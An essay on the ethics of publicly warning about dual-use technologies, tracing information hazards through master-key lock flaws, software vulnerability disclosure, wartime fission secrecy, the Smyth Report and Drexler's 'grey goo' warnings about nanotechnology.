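# Warning the Public About Catastrophic Misuse of a Technology Without Helping Those Who Would Misuse It

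## The author's choice and the kinds of information that can do harm

Many technologies are dual use, meaning that people can use them for both good and harm. The knowledge that helps a health agency prepare for a dangerous virus can also help someone who wants to spread one. Anyone who writes about such a technology for the public, and believes that someone could use it to kill a great many people, must choose whether to describe the danger. A description may lead governments and scientists to build defences, but it may also give malicious readers an idea they would not otherwise have had. Physicists faced this choice in 1939, when they realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. Writers on nanotechnology, virology and artificial intelligence have faced it since.

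Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biological knowledge can't be neatly divided into safe and dangerous. A harmless-looking discovery about how a common medicine works could help someone trying to defeat it, while a worrying result may save lives because it "raises the alarm". An author therefore has to judge each case, mostly by deciding how much to write and for whom.

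### From silence to full detail

Door locks are a harmless example. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze (2003) described a flaw he had found in most master-keyed locks. Offices and dormitories use these locks so that each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. Anyone with a single lock and its ordinary key could work out the building's master key. Someone writing about these locks for the public has roughly five options, from least to most open.

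| Option | What the writer would publish about master-keyed locks |
|---|---|
| Silence about the technology | Nothing |
| Benefits only | Master keying spares a caretaker from carrying a hundred keys |
| General warning | Master-keyed systems can be less secure than their buyers believe |
| Warning with a mechanism | A person with one lock and its key can work out the master key |
| Full technical detail | The procedure, step by step |

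Writing only about the benefits of a technology that also has serious dangers is one-sided optimism. Writers may do this for reasons other than salesmanship or naivety. Lewis and colleagues describe one possible compromise between openness and secrecy, which is to deliberately avoid highlighting forms of misuse that a reader could infer from a discovery. They add that such obscurity has its own drawbacks and may not last as the scientific literature becomes easier to read.

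An author can also choose who receives the information and when. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, 2007 guidance from an American biosecurity advisory board, describes the decision as "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one" and splits it into content, timing and distribution. On content, researchers can publish a finding as it stands, add context, or separate the useful science from the worrying details. They can publish at once or wait for an endpoint agreed in advance, after which the risk is lower. They can tell everyone, nobody, or only people with a need to know. The last option is restricted disclosure, which means giving sensitive findings only to vetted people, such as officials or defenders. The board wanted any restriction to be a rare exception.

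Private warning and delay can thus be combined with every level of detail in the table. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, routinely combines them. It sends a full technical report to the company responsible and starts a 90-day clock. If the company releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix; if not, it publishes at the deadline. The team set a deadline because private warning alone had worked badly. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had earlier spent more than a decade letting companies choose the date, and that many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. By July 2025, only 95 of the 2,131 flaws handled under the deadline policy had become public without a patch. Private warning worked less well for Richard Feynman during the Manhattan Project. In Blaze's retelling, Feynman showed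 Army officials how easily he could open most of the safes at Los Alamos, and they responded with a memo ordering staff to keep him away from their safes.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also issued a public notice within about a week of each private report. The notice gives the company, the product and the dates, but nothing about the flaw itself. Willis (2025), announcing the change for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, as updated on November 3, 2026, still follows this practice, listing flaws that the team reported to Apple on October 30, with deadlines in late January. The public notice is almost purely a general warning, while the company gets the details privately and a fixed date is set for disclosing the rest.

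Delaying disclosure works only while the information stays secret. In August 2026 security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that under the right conditions either flaw let an outsider run code on a server. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because current AI models can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack so quickly. The process broke down at the very end, and many sites went offline while they waited for the release on October 21.

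Software, however, is an easy case for delaying disclosure, because developers can write a patch in weeks and everyone knows when the delay should end. An author who worries about a new kind of weapon often has no single company to warn and no date by which a defence will exist.

### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplies most of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which does harm in more obvious ways. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis corrects some common misreadings. The hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create one even if the technology later proves safe. The harm need not fall on the person who learns the information,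 although it does in the case of a film spoiler. There should also be some specific reason to expect harm, because the term becomes useless if it is applied to all of biology.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can carry risk, and three of them matter most to an author deciding whether to warn.

A *data hazard* is the risk posed by specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genome of a lethal pathogen. In the lock example, those details are the step-by-step procedure.

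An *idea hazard* is the risk that a general idea will do harm even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes learning that a thing is possible is enough, because a developer who knows that someone has succeeded is more likely to try. In the lock example, the idea is that someone can work out the master key from one lock and one key. A competent locksmith who heard only that could probably reconstruct the rest.

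An *attention hazard* is the added risk from drawing notice to something dangerous that is already public. It is the least intuitive of the three because the information is already available. Bostrom argues that attention still helps an attacker, who has countless ways to do damage and must search among them for a good one. Anyone who points to the most potent option shortens that search, and defenders do this especially effectively when they talk mainly about their worst weaknesses. The lock flaw had circulated as folklore for decades, and people had posted instructions online as much as 15 years earlier. Then a *New York Times* reporter wrote about Blaze's paper on the front page of the business section, and many people who had never thought about master keys heard of the flaw in one day.

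The distinction matters because the usual compromise, giving the warning but omitting the details, removes only the data hazard. The warning still conveys the idea and draws attention to it. Attackers can also sometimes recover the omitted details. Google Project Zero has seen attackers study security patches and quickly work out the flaws behind them, even when the company and the researcher tried to withhold the technical data.

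The distinction also helps make sense of the letters that Blaze received from angry locksmiths. Most complained both that everyone already knew about the flaw and that it was much too dangerous to publish. Both complaints could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths and experienced burglars, because a newspaper story could still add risk by reaching people outside the trade. So the complaints don't quite cancel each other out, which was Blaze's reason for dismissing them. The locksmiths had described an attention hazard, though that doesn't settle whether it outweighed the benefit to their customers.

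How much a general warning gives away depends on how far it narrows an attacker's search. All complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from an announcement that someone has found one in a particular Android component, which is why Project Zero is comfortable with its weekly notices. An attacker learns much more from hearing that there is a cheap way to defeat a building's master key. A warning about a whole field of technology usually gives away little, but it gives away more when the author singles out one application as the worst. Style also matters. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event leaves dormant, which makes it harder to hold the general public's attention safely.

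The likely readers matter too. A lone criminal can exploit a flaw in a bank's software, but only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge. Lewis and colleagues base a rule on such differences, and it runs against the common defence that "they could have found it anyway". Publishing an easily found idea does little harm when the plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, because they have it or soon will. But if they are many and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy idea can be risky, because a lot of them would never have found it themselves.

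### The case for withholding and the case for speaking

The argument for withholding information is that people who want to do harm read what others publish, and some of them will use it. Bruce Schneier opposes secrecy about security flaws, but in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003) he presents this argument fairly, using the example of SQL Slammer, a computer worm that had spread earlier that year. Its author might never have written it without public information about the flaw it exploited. The argument is stronger when the possible harm is mass death, because an author cannot take back a published idea and because, as Lewis and colleagues argue, uncertainty about the size of a danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Withholding also guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each publish alone, so the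 one who most overrates the benefits decides for everyone.

The argument for speaking openly dates back at least to 1853, when the lockmaker A. C. Hobbs made it in a passage that Blaze reprints in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," Hobbs wrote, and already know more about it than honest people can teach them. He compared the complaint about open discussion of locks to timid people's earlier fear that exposing the watering and adulteration of milk would teach the fraud. The milkmen already knew it, and only the customers learned anything. A century later, a standard manual on opening safes took the opposite view and advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it.

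Schneier focuses on the customer, arguing that "secrecy prevents people from assessing their own risk." Locks that resist the master-key attack already existed, but they sold poorly because buyers had no reason to ask for them. Blaze says the lock trade had known of the flaw for over half a century without warning anyone, while Schneier says it had known for more than a century. The silence did not keep the flaw from criminals. In 1994 a thief made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars.

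Hobbs's argument assumes that the rogues already know, which is not always true. It was true of picking locks and adulterating milk, which plenty of people had been trying to do for a long time, but it may be false of a technology that exists only in a few laboratories or in one author's head. Much of the disagreement about particular warnings is about what would have become known, and what people would have done, if the author had not published.

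Withholding information can also do harm, even when only data are withheld. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. Lewis and colleagues observe that this sharply limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories did obtain samples, their results contradicted the original finding about antitoxins. Keeping the sequence secret had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked. Attempts at suppression can also draw attention to an idea. An adversary who notices one may conclude that the idea is valuable, as Bostrom warns, and a public quarrel over whether to publish something gives it more publicity than quiet publication would have. Withholding therefore works best when an author decides on it early, before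 the information has attracted attention.

An enthusiastic account of a technology's benefits can do harm that silence does not, because it encourages readers to buy, fund or vote for the technology while withholding what they need to judge it. Readers cannot consent to, regulate or prepare for dangers they have not heard of. Schneier supposes that some buyers of master-keyed locks would have done without master keying had they known of the danger, and that others would have pressed the makers for something better. Those buyers could have changed their locks, but a person exposed to an engineered epidemic has no such way out and depends on legislators and health agencies, who also learn about new technologies partly from what their promoters write. According to Bostrom, the danger in some cases lies in partial information, and the best response may then be to provide more information.

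Describing only a technology's benefits may also offer little protection. A reader looking for a weapon will search a list of impressive capabilities for one, while readers who might have prepared a defence have nothing to prompt them. If the misuse is easy to infer from the benefits, leaving it out mostly keeps it from the people who could defend against it. The author's decision is harder when the misuse is not obvious, because the omission may then protect someone.

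### Research, publication and release

Deciding whether to write about a danger is separate from deciding whether to do the research that creates it or to release a product that carries it. People often mix up these decisions. Blaze, for example, complained that some people had confused reporting the lock flaw with causing it. The makers had chosen to sell master-keyed systems, and kept selling them, long before Blaze decided to publish his paper, and no door would have been safer if he had decided not to.

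Governments have different tools for controlling whether research is done and whether it is published. Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* lists several that Congress could apply to worrying biological research: screening projects before funding them, reviewing papers before publication, licensing researchers, and confining the work to the most secure laboratories. Only the review of papers directly concerns publication, and any of these measures might reduce the number and quality of studies. The two decisions affect each other. A laboratory that never runs an experiment has no result to suppress, which is one reason Lewis and colleagues want researchers to think about hazards before the work starts rather than when the manuscript is ready. But an author can oppose a line of research and still describe its dangers in public, or support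 it and leave them out. A company can likewise publish a frank warning about its own product and still sell it.

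## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945: physicists who tried to keep silent

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing their findings on uranium, though not to stop studying it. Late the previous year Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Germany, had discovered that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Nobody yet knew how many new neutrons each split released, but if it was more than one, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power an electricity plant or a bomb.

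### An appeal that one laboratory could defeat

Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a way to start one. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 account by the historian Weart based on letters and interviews, describes Szilard's first attempt at a pact. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from his patents, and they weren't used to keeping science secret.

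Szilard tried again in January 1939 at Columbia University in New York, where Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory he believed was working on fission. He barely made a request, explaining that he was writing only in case he later had to send a cable, and he called the letter "merely a precaution, and we hope an unnecessary precaution". Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own uranium experiments without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March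 they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the Columbia papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. On March 31 their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

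Joliot-Curie refused. In early April he cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then cabled that he would publish. According to Weart's reconstruction, his team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared that losing credit for discoveries would cost them the money to develop it. Joliot-Curie also disliked secrecy on principle. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they could tell, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An appeal from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them. On April 19 Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. His refusal illustrates the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision to publish settled the matter for everyone.

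Popular journalism helped defeat the plan. On February 24 Science Service, an American agency that supplied science news to the press, released a story about the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. In March it wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result. The Paris team cited the Washington story as evidence that the finding was already public. Szilard cabled back that the Washington physicists had seen a different and harmless effect, but by then the French had made up their minds.

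On April 22 *Nature* printed a second Paris paper, which estimated the number of neutrons released in each fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was really possible. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of the University of Hamburg wrote to the War Office that a vastly more powerful explosive was probably feasible. They wrote that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others" (quoted by Weapons and Warfare). The physicist Georg Joos independently alerted the Reich Ministry of Education.

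Weart concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously", which seems too strong. The same paper led George Thomson to warn the British government, and within a year physicists in Britain had worked out that a uranium bomb was feasible. Their work eventually led to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, while Germany never built a working reactor. Publication alerted both sides, but Germany's enemies made more use of the warning. A pact might still have delayed progress, because only teams in Paris and at Columbia were then doing the crucial experiment. But German chemists had discovered fission, and the press had already reported the idea of an explosive chain reaction.

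### Censorship without a government

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot-Curie that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that physicists might later set up "a sort of second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper in which he found a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor would work. He withheld it, and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back his thesis. He recognised that not publishing hurt young physicists more than established ones, and proposed paying them compensation. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing. At its meeting in April 1940, the only response Szilard got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

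By then Anderson and Fermi had a more sensitive result, having found in the spring of 1940 that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, had changed his mind and also asked Fermi to keep it secret.

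In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting what later proved to be the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner had not realised this. Szilard persuaded him to delay it, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way when there was none. In June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a closely related result from two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Individual discretion would never have been enough, because authors could not withhold ideas whose danger they had not noticed.

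Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a better way to keep sensitive fission research out of the journals. He used his new position in a division of the National Research Council to ask editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered American fission research, with no government involvement. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such an arrangement six months earlier.

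The war had changed minds, as France was collapsing while Breit wrote his letters. Breit also had an easier task than Szilard, who had needed every laboratory in several countries to agree. Breit needed the agreement of a few editors in one country, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. He also had an official position, which Szilard lacked. The promise of later publication also helped, since it addressed the French worry about credit. In 1946, the army told the journal's editor that it wanted to relax wartime secrecy and release useful scientific information where this was safe (APS News, 2024).

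### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how strongly German graphite absorbed neutrons and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. According to this argument, Bothe would have known that something was wrong with his result if he had seen the American figure.

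Much of this story comes from Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, who increasingly blamed Bothe after the war. In 1967 he told an interviewer that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment and that his colleagues had believed the result. The historian Mark Walker has challenged Heisenberg's claims. For *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) translated the German wartime reports and recalculated Bothe's experiment, and found that air gaps had made no real difference. Bothe's graphite contained more impurities than any that Fermi's team considered. He was therefore right that German graphite was impractical, but he wrongly attributed most of the absorption to the carbon itself.

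German scientists discovered the impurities without help from an American paper. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found them within months of Bothe's experiment, and the army acknowledged them in its February 1942 review of the project. The army rejected graphite anyway, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Siemens, which supplied Bothe's graphite, had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940. Coke of every kind was so scarce that Hitler feared for steel production.

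The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi got the same puzzling results, and a manufacturer refused to do the research needed to make purer graphite. The next month, Szilard wrote that other moderators looked more promising. According to Park and colleagues, the Americans were able to use graphite because they had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and a wartime priority high enough to commandeer the largest graphite company's production. They also think Fermi's secret 1940 figure came out close to the true value by mistake.

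All this makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that Pegram's decision kept Germany from building a reactor. If Columbia had published in the summer of 1940, the figure could have reached Heidelberg before Bothe's experiment, and the Germans might have started looking for purer graphite well before the army lost patience, though they would still have needed the coke. Weart adds that Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first, and Germany's shortages are no evidence of what the Soviets might have done with the figure.

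The secret itself seems to have held. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes questions that German intelligence sent in early 1945 to an FBI-controlled radio station that it believed its own agent was running. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans were producing heavy water, although the huge American reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, used graphite.

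### What the silence gave away

Withholding papers also risked alerting readers who knew what the journals should contain. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942 Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals. He found that nobody had cited his discovery and that articles on fission had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

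Flyorov was right, but his inference probably gets too much credit for starting the Soviet programme. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military work on atomic energy a year before Flyorov, without any clue from the journals. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, the spy John Cairncross had been passing secret British documents to Moscow since 1941. A short biography from Scientific Russia says that the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work. Still, Igor Golovin, an associate of the programme's scientific leader, called the lack of an American response "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. The silence led a well-placed reader to suspect the truth, and Soviet spies could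 then check it.

German physicists could have noticed the same gap in publications but apparently did not. In 1945 the British held ten of them in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations. After hearing about Hiroshima, Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, though he had the date slightly wrong. Wellerstein thinks the Germans believed they were ahead and saw no need to check.

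General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, seems to have understood that no activity at all would look odd. His biographer Stan Norris tells the story in a comment on Wellerstein's article. In June 1944 American officials had caught some German agents, and security officers wanted to use them to tell Berlin that nobody in the United States was working on atomic energy. Groves overruled them and had the agents report a small academic effort by people outside the project.

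Science fiction raised a similar problem. Fission was public knowledge before the censorship began, and by the early 1940s atomic bombs had become a staple of science journalism and fiction, according to Wellerstein's *Death dust, 1941* (2014). In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent sent to stop an enemy from using an atomic bomb. The warring sides were the Sixa and the Seilla, which are Axis and Allies spelled backwards. Several pages explained uranium and bombs in more detail than the plot needed. On March 8 Arthur Riley, an army counter-intelligence agent, arrived unannounced at the office of the editor, John W. Campbell, as Flying Cars and Food Pills recounts. Cartmill's home town, Manhattan Beach, added to the suspicion because it shared a name with the Manhattan Project. Riley also asked his colleagues in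 California to watch Cartmill, according to the writer Robert Silverberg, quoted in Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008).

Cartmill told investigators that most of the technical material came from Campbell's letters, and Campbell said it was all available in public libraries. Lobner's *Deadline*, drawing on Albert Berger's 1984 study of the investigation, reports that the authorities charged neither man. Officials still saw a risk that such stories would set the public speculating about real projects, or help workers who knew only their own part of the secret guess the rest. Both are attention hazards, since the information was already public.

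The fan magazine *Scientifictionist (1946)* says Campbell talked army officials out of banning such stories by arguing that a ban would give the enemy a "deadly tip-off". This is a second-hand report from two years later, and Campbell may well have been its source. The reasoning is sound, though, because *Astounding* had been running atomic stories since before America entered the war, and a sudden stop would have stood out, just as the missing papers stood out to Flyorov. The argument doesn't apply to writers who have never mentioned a subject, since their continued silence reveals nothing.

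### The Smyth Report

After Hiroshima, nobody could hide that an atomic bomb was possible. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a technical history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman personally approved the release. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, says he knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon appeared within days of its first use.

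Smyth wanted citizens to be able to make decisions about atomic energy. He explained in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that he did not expect most of them to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to everyone else. Groves had a different reason for supporting the book. About half a million people had worked on the project, and many would soon want to talk about it. In his foreword he told them that the book contained everything they could safely discuss and that anyone who disclosed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth later found it curious that the officials responsible for secrecy had also wanted an extensive report, and thought events had proved them right.

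One senior official was less keen to publish the report. In a note reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), he explained that its purpose was "to backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" after the bomb's first use. He wrote that he and his advisers would much rather have published nothing if the government could have prevented such statements. But he expected people to talk anyway, and preferred an account that officials had checked.

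The rules allowed Smyth to include information that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs", which in practice favoured basic physics. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes how Groves and his advisers removed most of the chemistry, metallurgy and weapon design. One of their tests was whether an average scientist could do the work without supplies he could not get, and Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied". They also told him to add more names, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. The selection misled readers about where the effort had gone, giving only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

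Before publication, critics inside the government argued that the report would help the Soviet Union too much. British officials also disliked the idea of publishing it and gave way only under pressure. Szilard criticised the report after it came out, although Wellerstein thinks he was mainly looking for a way to attack Groves.

The critics had a point about ideas, because leaving out the details did not stop readers from working some of them out. Physicists in Pennsylvania who had not been given the secrets used the report as the starting point for seminars. They extrapolated "into dangerous territory", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* puts it, and by early 1946 had compiled their notes into a book manuscript. Soviet physicists could presumably have done the same.

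In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist Frank von Hippel accepts that countries interested in nuclear weapons found the Smyth Report useful for teaching, but stresses that they had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Its scientists tested a copy before any design of their own because they feared execution if the first test failed. The report probably saved them some time in training people and confirming which approaches had worked, but a country without spies would have had more to learn from it.

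## Nanotechnology: Drexler's decision to describe the dangers with the benefits

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had to decide how to write about machines that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas the fission physicists had argued about a weapon that governments might build within a few years. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous. In one chapter, "Engines of Destruction", he described how the technology could wipe out life on Earth, and readers remembered the phrase "grey goo". Drexler later regretted the phrase, but not writing about the dangers.

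### Machines that build machines

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman said he knew of no physical law against "maneuvering things atom by atom", and living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Drexler proposed artificial versions, which he called assemblers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against the right spot on a workpiece until it bonded there, then fetch the next one. With the right instructions it could build almost anything, including another assembler. One assembler would take far too long to make anything big enough to see, but if it and its copies kept copying themselves, there would soon be trillions.

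Drexler thought assemblers would make goods cheap, repair diseased cells and make space accessible. He popularised the word "nanotechnology" for this technology, although MIT Technology Review credits the word to the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for precision machining.

The copying was also the source of the best-known danger. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones, that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. Besides accidents, he worried about dangers including malicious abuse, an arms race and oppressive governments using the technology, according to a summary of the book by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 1986. Drexler suggested sealed laboratories for risky experiments and assemblers that could make only approved products. He also wanted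 a large, open consortium to develop the core technology, so that countries would have less reason to suspect each other of preparing for war. He expected local bans to fail because they would drive the work underground or abroad.

Drexler thus described how a catastrophe could happen, as Blaze did with master keys. But he had no procedure to disclose, unlike Blaze, who could have given one to a burglar.

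### Whether to publish, and what to include

Drexler seems to have kept quiet at first. Ed Regis, who wrote a book about him called *Nano*, reports in Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* that the physical risks kept Drexler "mum about nanotechnology for three or four years" after he had the idea. The dates roughly fit, since Drexler began thinking about molecular machines as an MIT student in the 1970s and published his first technical paper on them in 1981. Carroll (2001), in *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*, also reports that Drexler considered keeping his thoughts to himself, but dates this to the 1980s.

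Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who worked with Drexler, told Carroll how the group settled the question. "If you don't discuss it, someone else would come along and develop it," he said, and Carroll adds that their intentions might be worse. Merkle compared the problem to computer security, where he thought pretending that attackers won't find a hole was self-defeating. Both reports are second-hand. There seems to be no published account of the silence in Drexler's own words, and he doesn't mention it in his 2004 article about the book.

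Merkle's comparison, like Hobbs's defence of open talk about locks, depends on the assumption that attackers are already looking. But few people in 1980 were trying to build assemblers, even though Feynman's talk had been in print for twenty years. Silence might have delayed the idea. But once Drexler had decided to publish it, leaving out the dangers would have protected very little, because a reader who learns of a machine that copies itself can work out without help that it might not stop.

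In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), an article for a British higher-education newspaper, Drexler explained why he had described the dangers. In 1986 he had feared that the public would be so taken with benefits such as a cure for cancer or an end to dependence on hydrocarbon fuels that they would ignore the downsides. He sketched a worst case so that people learning about the technology would also consider the risks. Several people had asked him what he would do differently if he could go back twenty years, and he answered that he still thought it would have been "irresponsible" to describe the benefits without addressing the risks.

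Drexler was less settled about how much to stress the dangers. In a 1992 interview, Eisenhart's *Nanotechnology*, he said that people who worried about the technology had agreed to admit openly that it could produce extremely dangerous things, but to more than balance this by talking about medicine, wealth and the environment. His "nightmare scenario" was that too much attention to destruction would lead governments to treat nanotechnology as a military secret, start an arms race and end up at war. This is an idea hazard in which the dangerous readers work for defence ministries. But by 2003 he was making an argument likely to interest those ministries. He told his critics that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

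Richard Slaughter, an early reviewer writing for Foresight International, saw a different problem with warnings from an enthusiast. He credited Drexler with not hiding the dangers but objected that the Foresight Institute was promoting nanotechnology while claiming to prepare the public for it, and that Drexler treated its arrival as inevitable. Readers of *Engines of Creation* could therefore discuss how to steer the technology, but hardly whether anyone should build it.

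### The trouble with "grey goo"

Drexler expected his worst-case scenario to cause some discomfort, but he did not foresee that swarms of self-replicating "nanobugs" would dominate the popular idea of advanced nanotechnology. In 2004 he named two things he would change.

The first was the name. He would have picked something "less appealingly alliterative" than "grey goo", and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have had a lower profile. It certainly would have, and it would also have made clear that somebody has to make such a thing on purpose, which "grey goo" does not. But a warning reaches few people if nobody repeats its name, and Drexler had written the passage to get readers' attention.

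The second was the picture of tiny roaming machines. Drexler wished he had started sooner to describe molecular manufacturing as the work of a desktop factory with nanoscale parts. Such a factory would be a big box with a cooling fan and, like a printer, could not move around on its own.

This second regret seems more important, because the picture had become wrong by Drexler's own standards. In *Nanosystems*, a technical book of 1992, he described factories that needed no free-living replicators. A part taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). But few people read *Nanosystems*, while the older image spread through novels, films and video games. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, did not publish their paper correcting it until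 June 2004, so for about twelve years the best-known warning about nanotechnology described a design that its author no longer recommended.

The correction was also hard to communicate. The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, announced that a nanotechnology pioneer had slain "grey goo myths". Drexler complained that an Australian newspaper reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and then, two sentences later, described his fear of nanotechnological weapons.

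Drexler wanted people to discuss weapons. Phoenix and Drexler argued that weapons would be easier to build than a runaway replicator and more likely to attract investment, so the danger should be treated as a matter of military competition and arms control. Drexler had held a similar view for years. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), he and his co-authors Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote that accidents seemed manageable and called abuse "the far greater problem". They added that the public has limited concern for long-term problems, and that nobody should waste it on illusory ones. Ten years later Peterson told Carroll that most researchers had at first worried mainly about accidents, and that many were reexamining deliberate abuse only after the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters.

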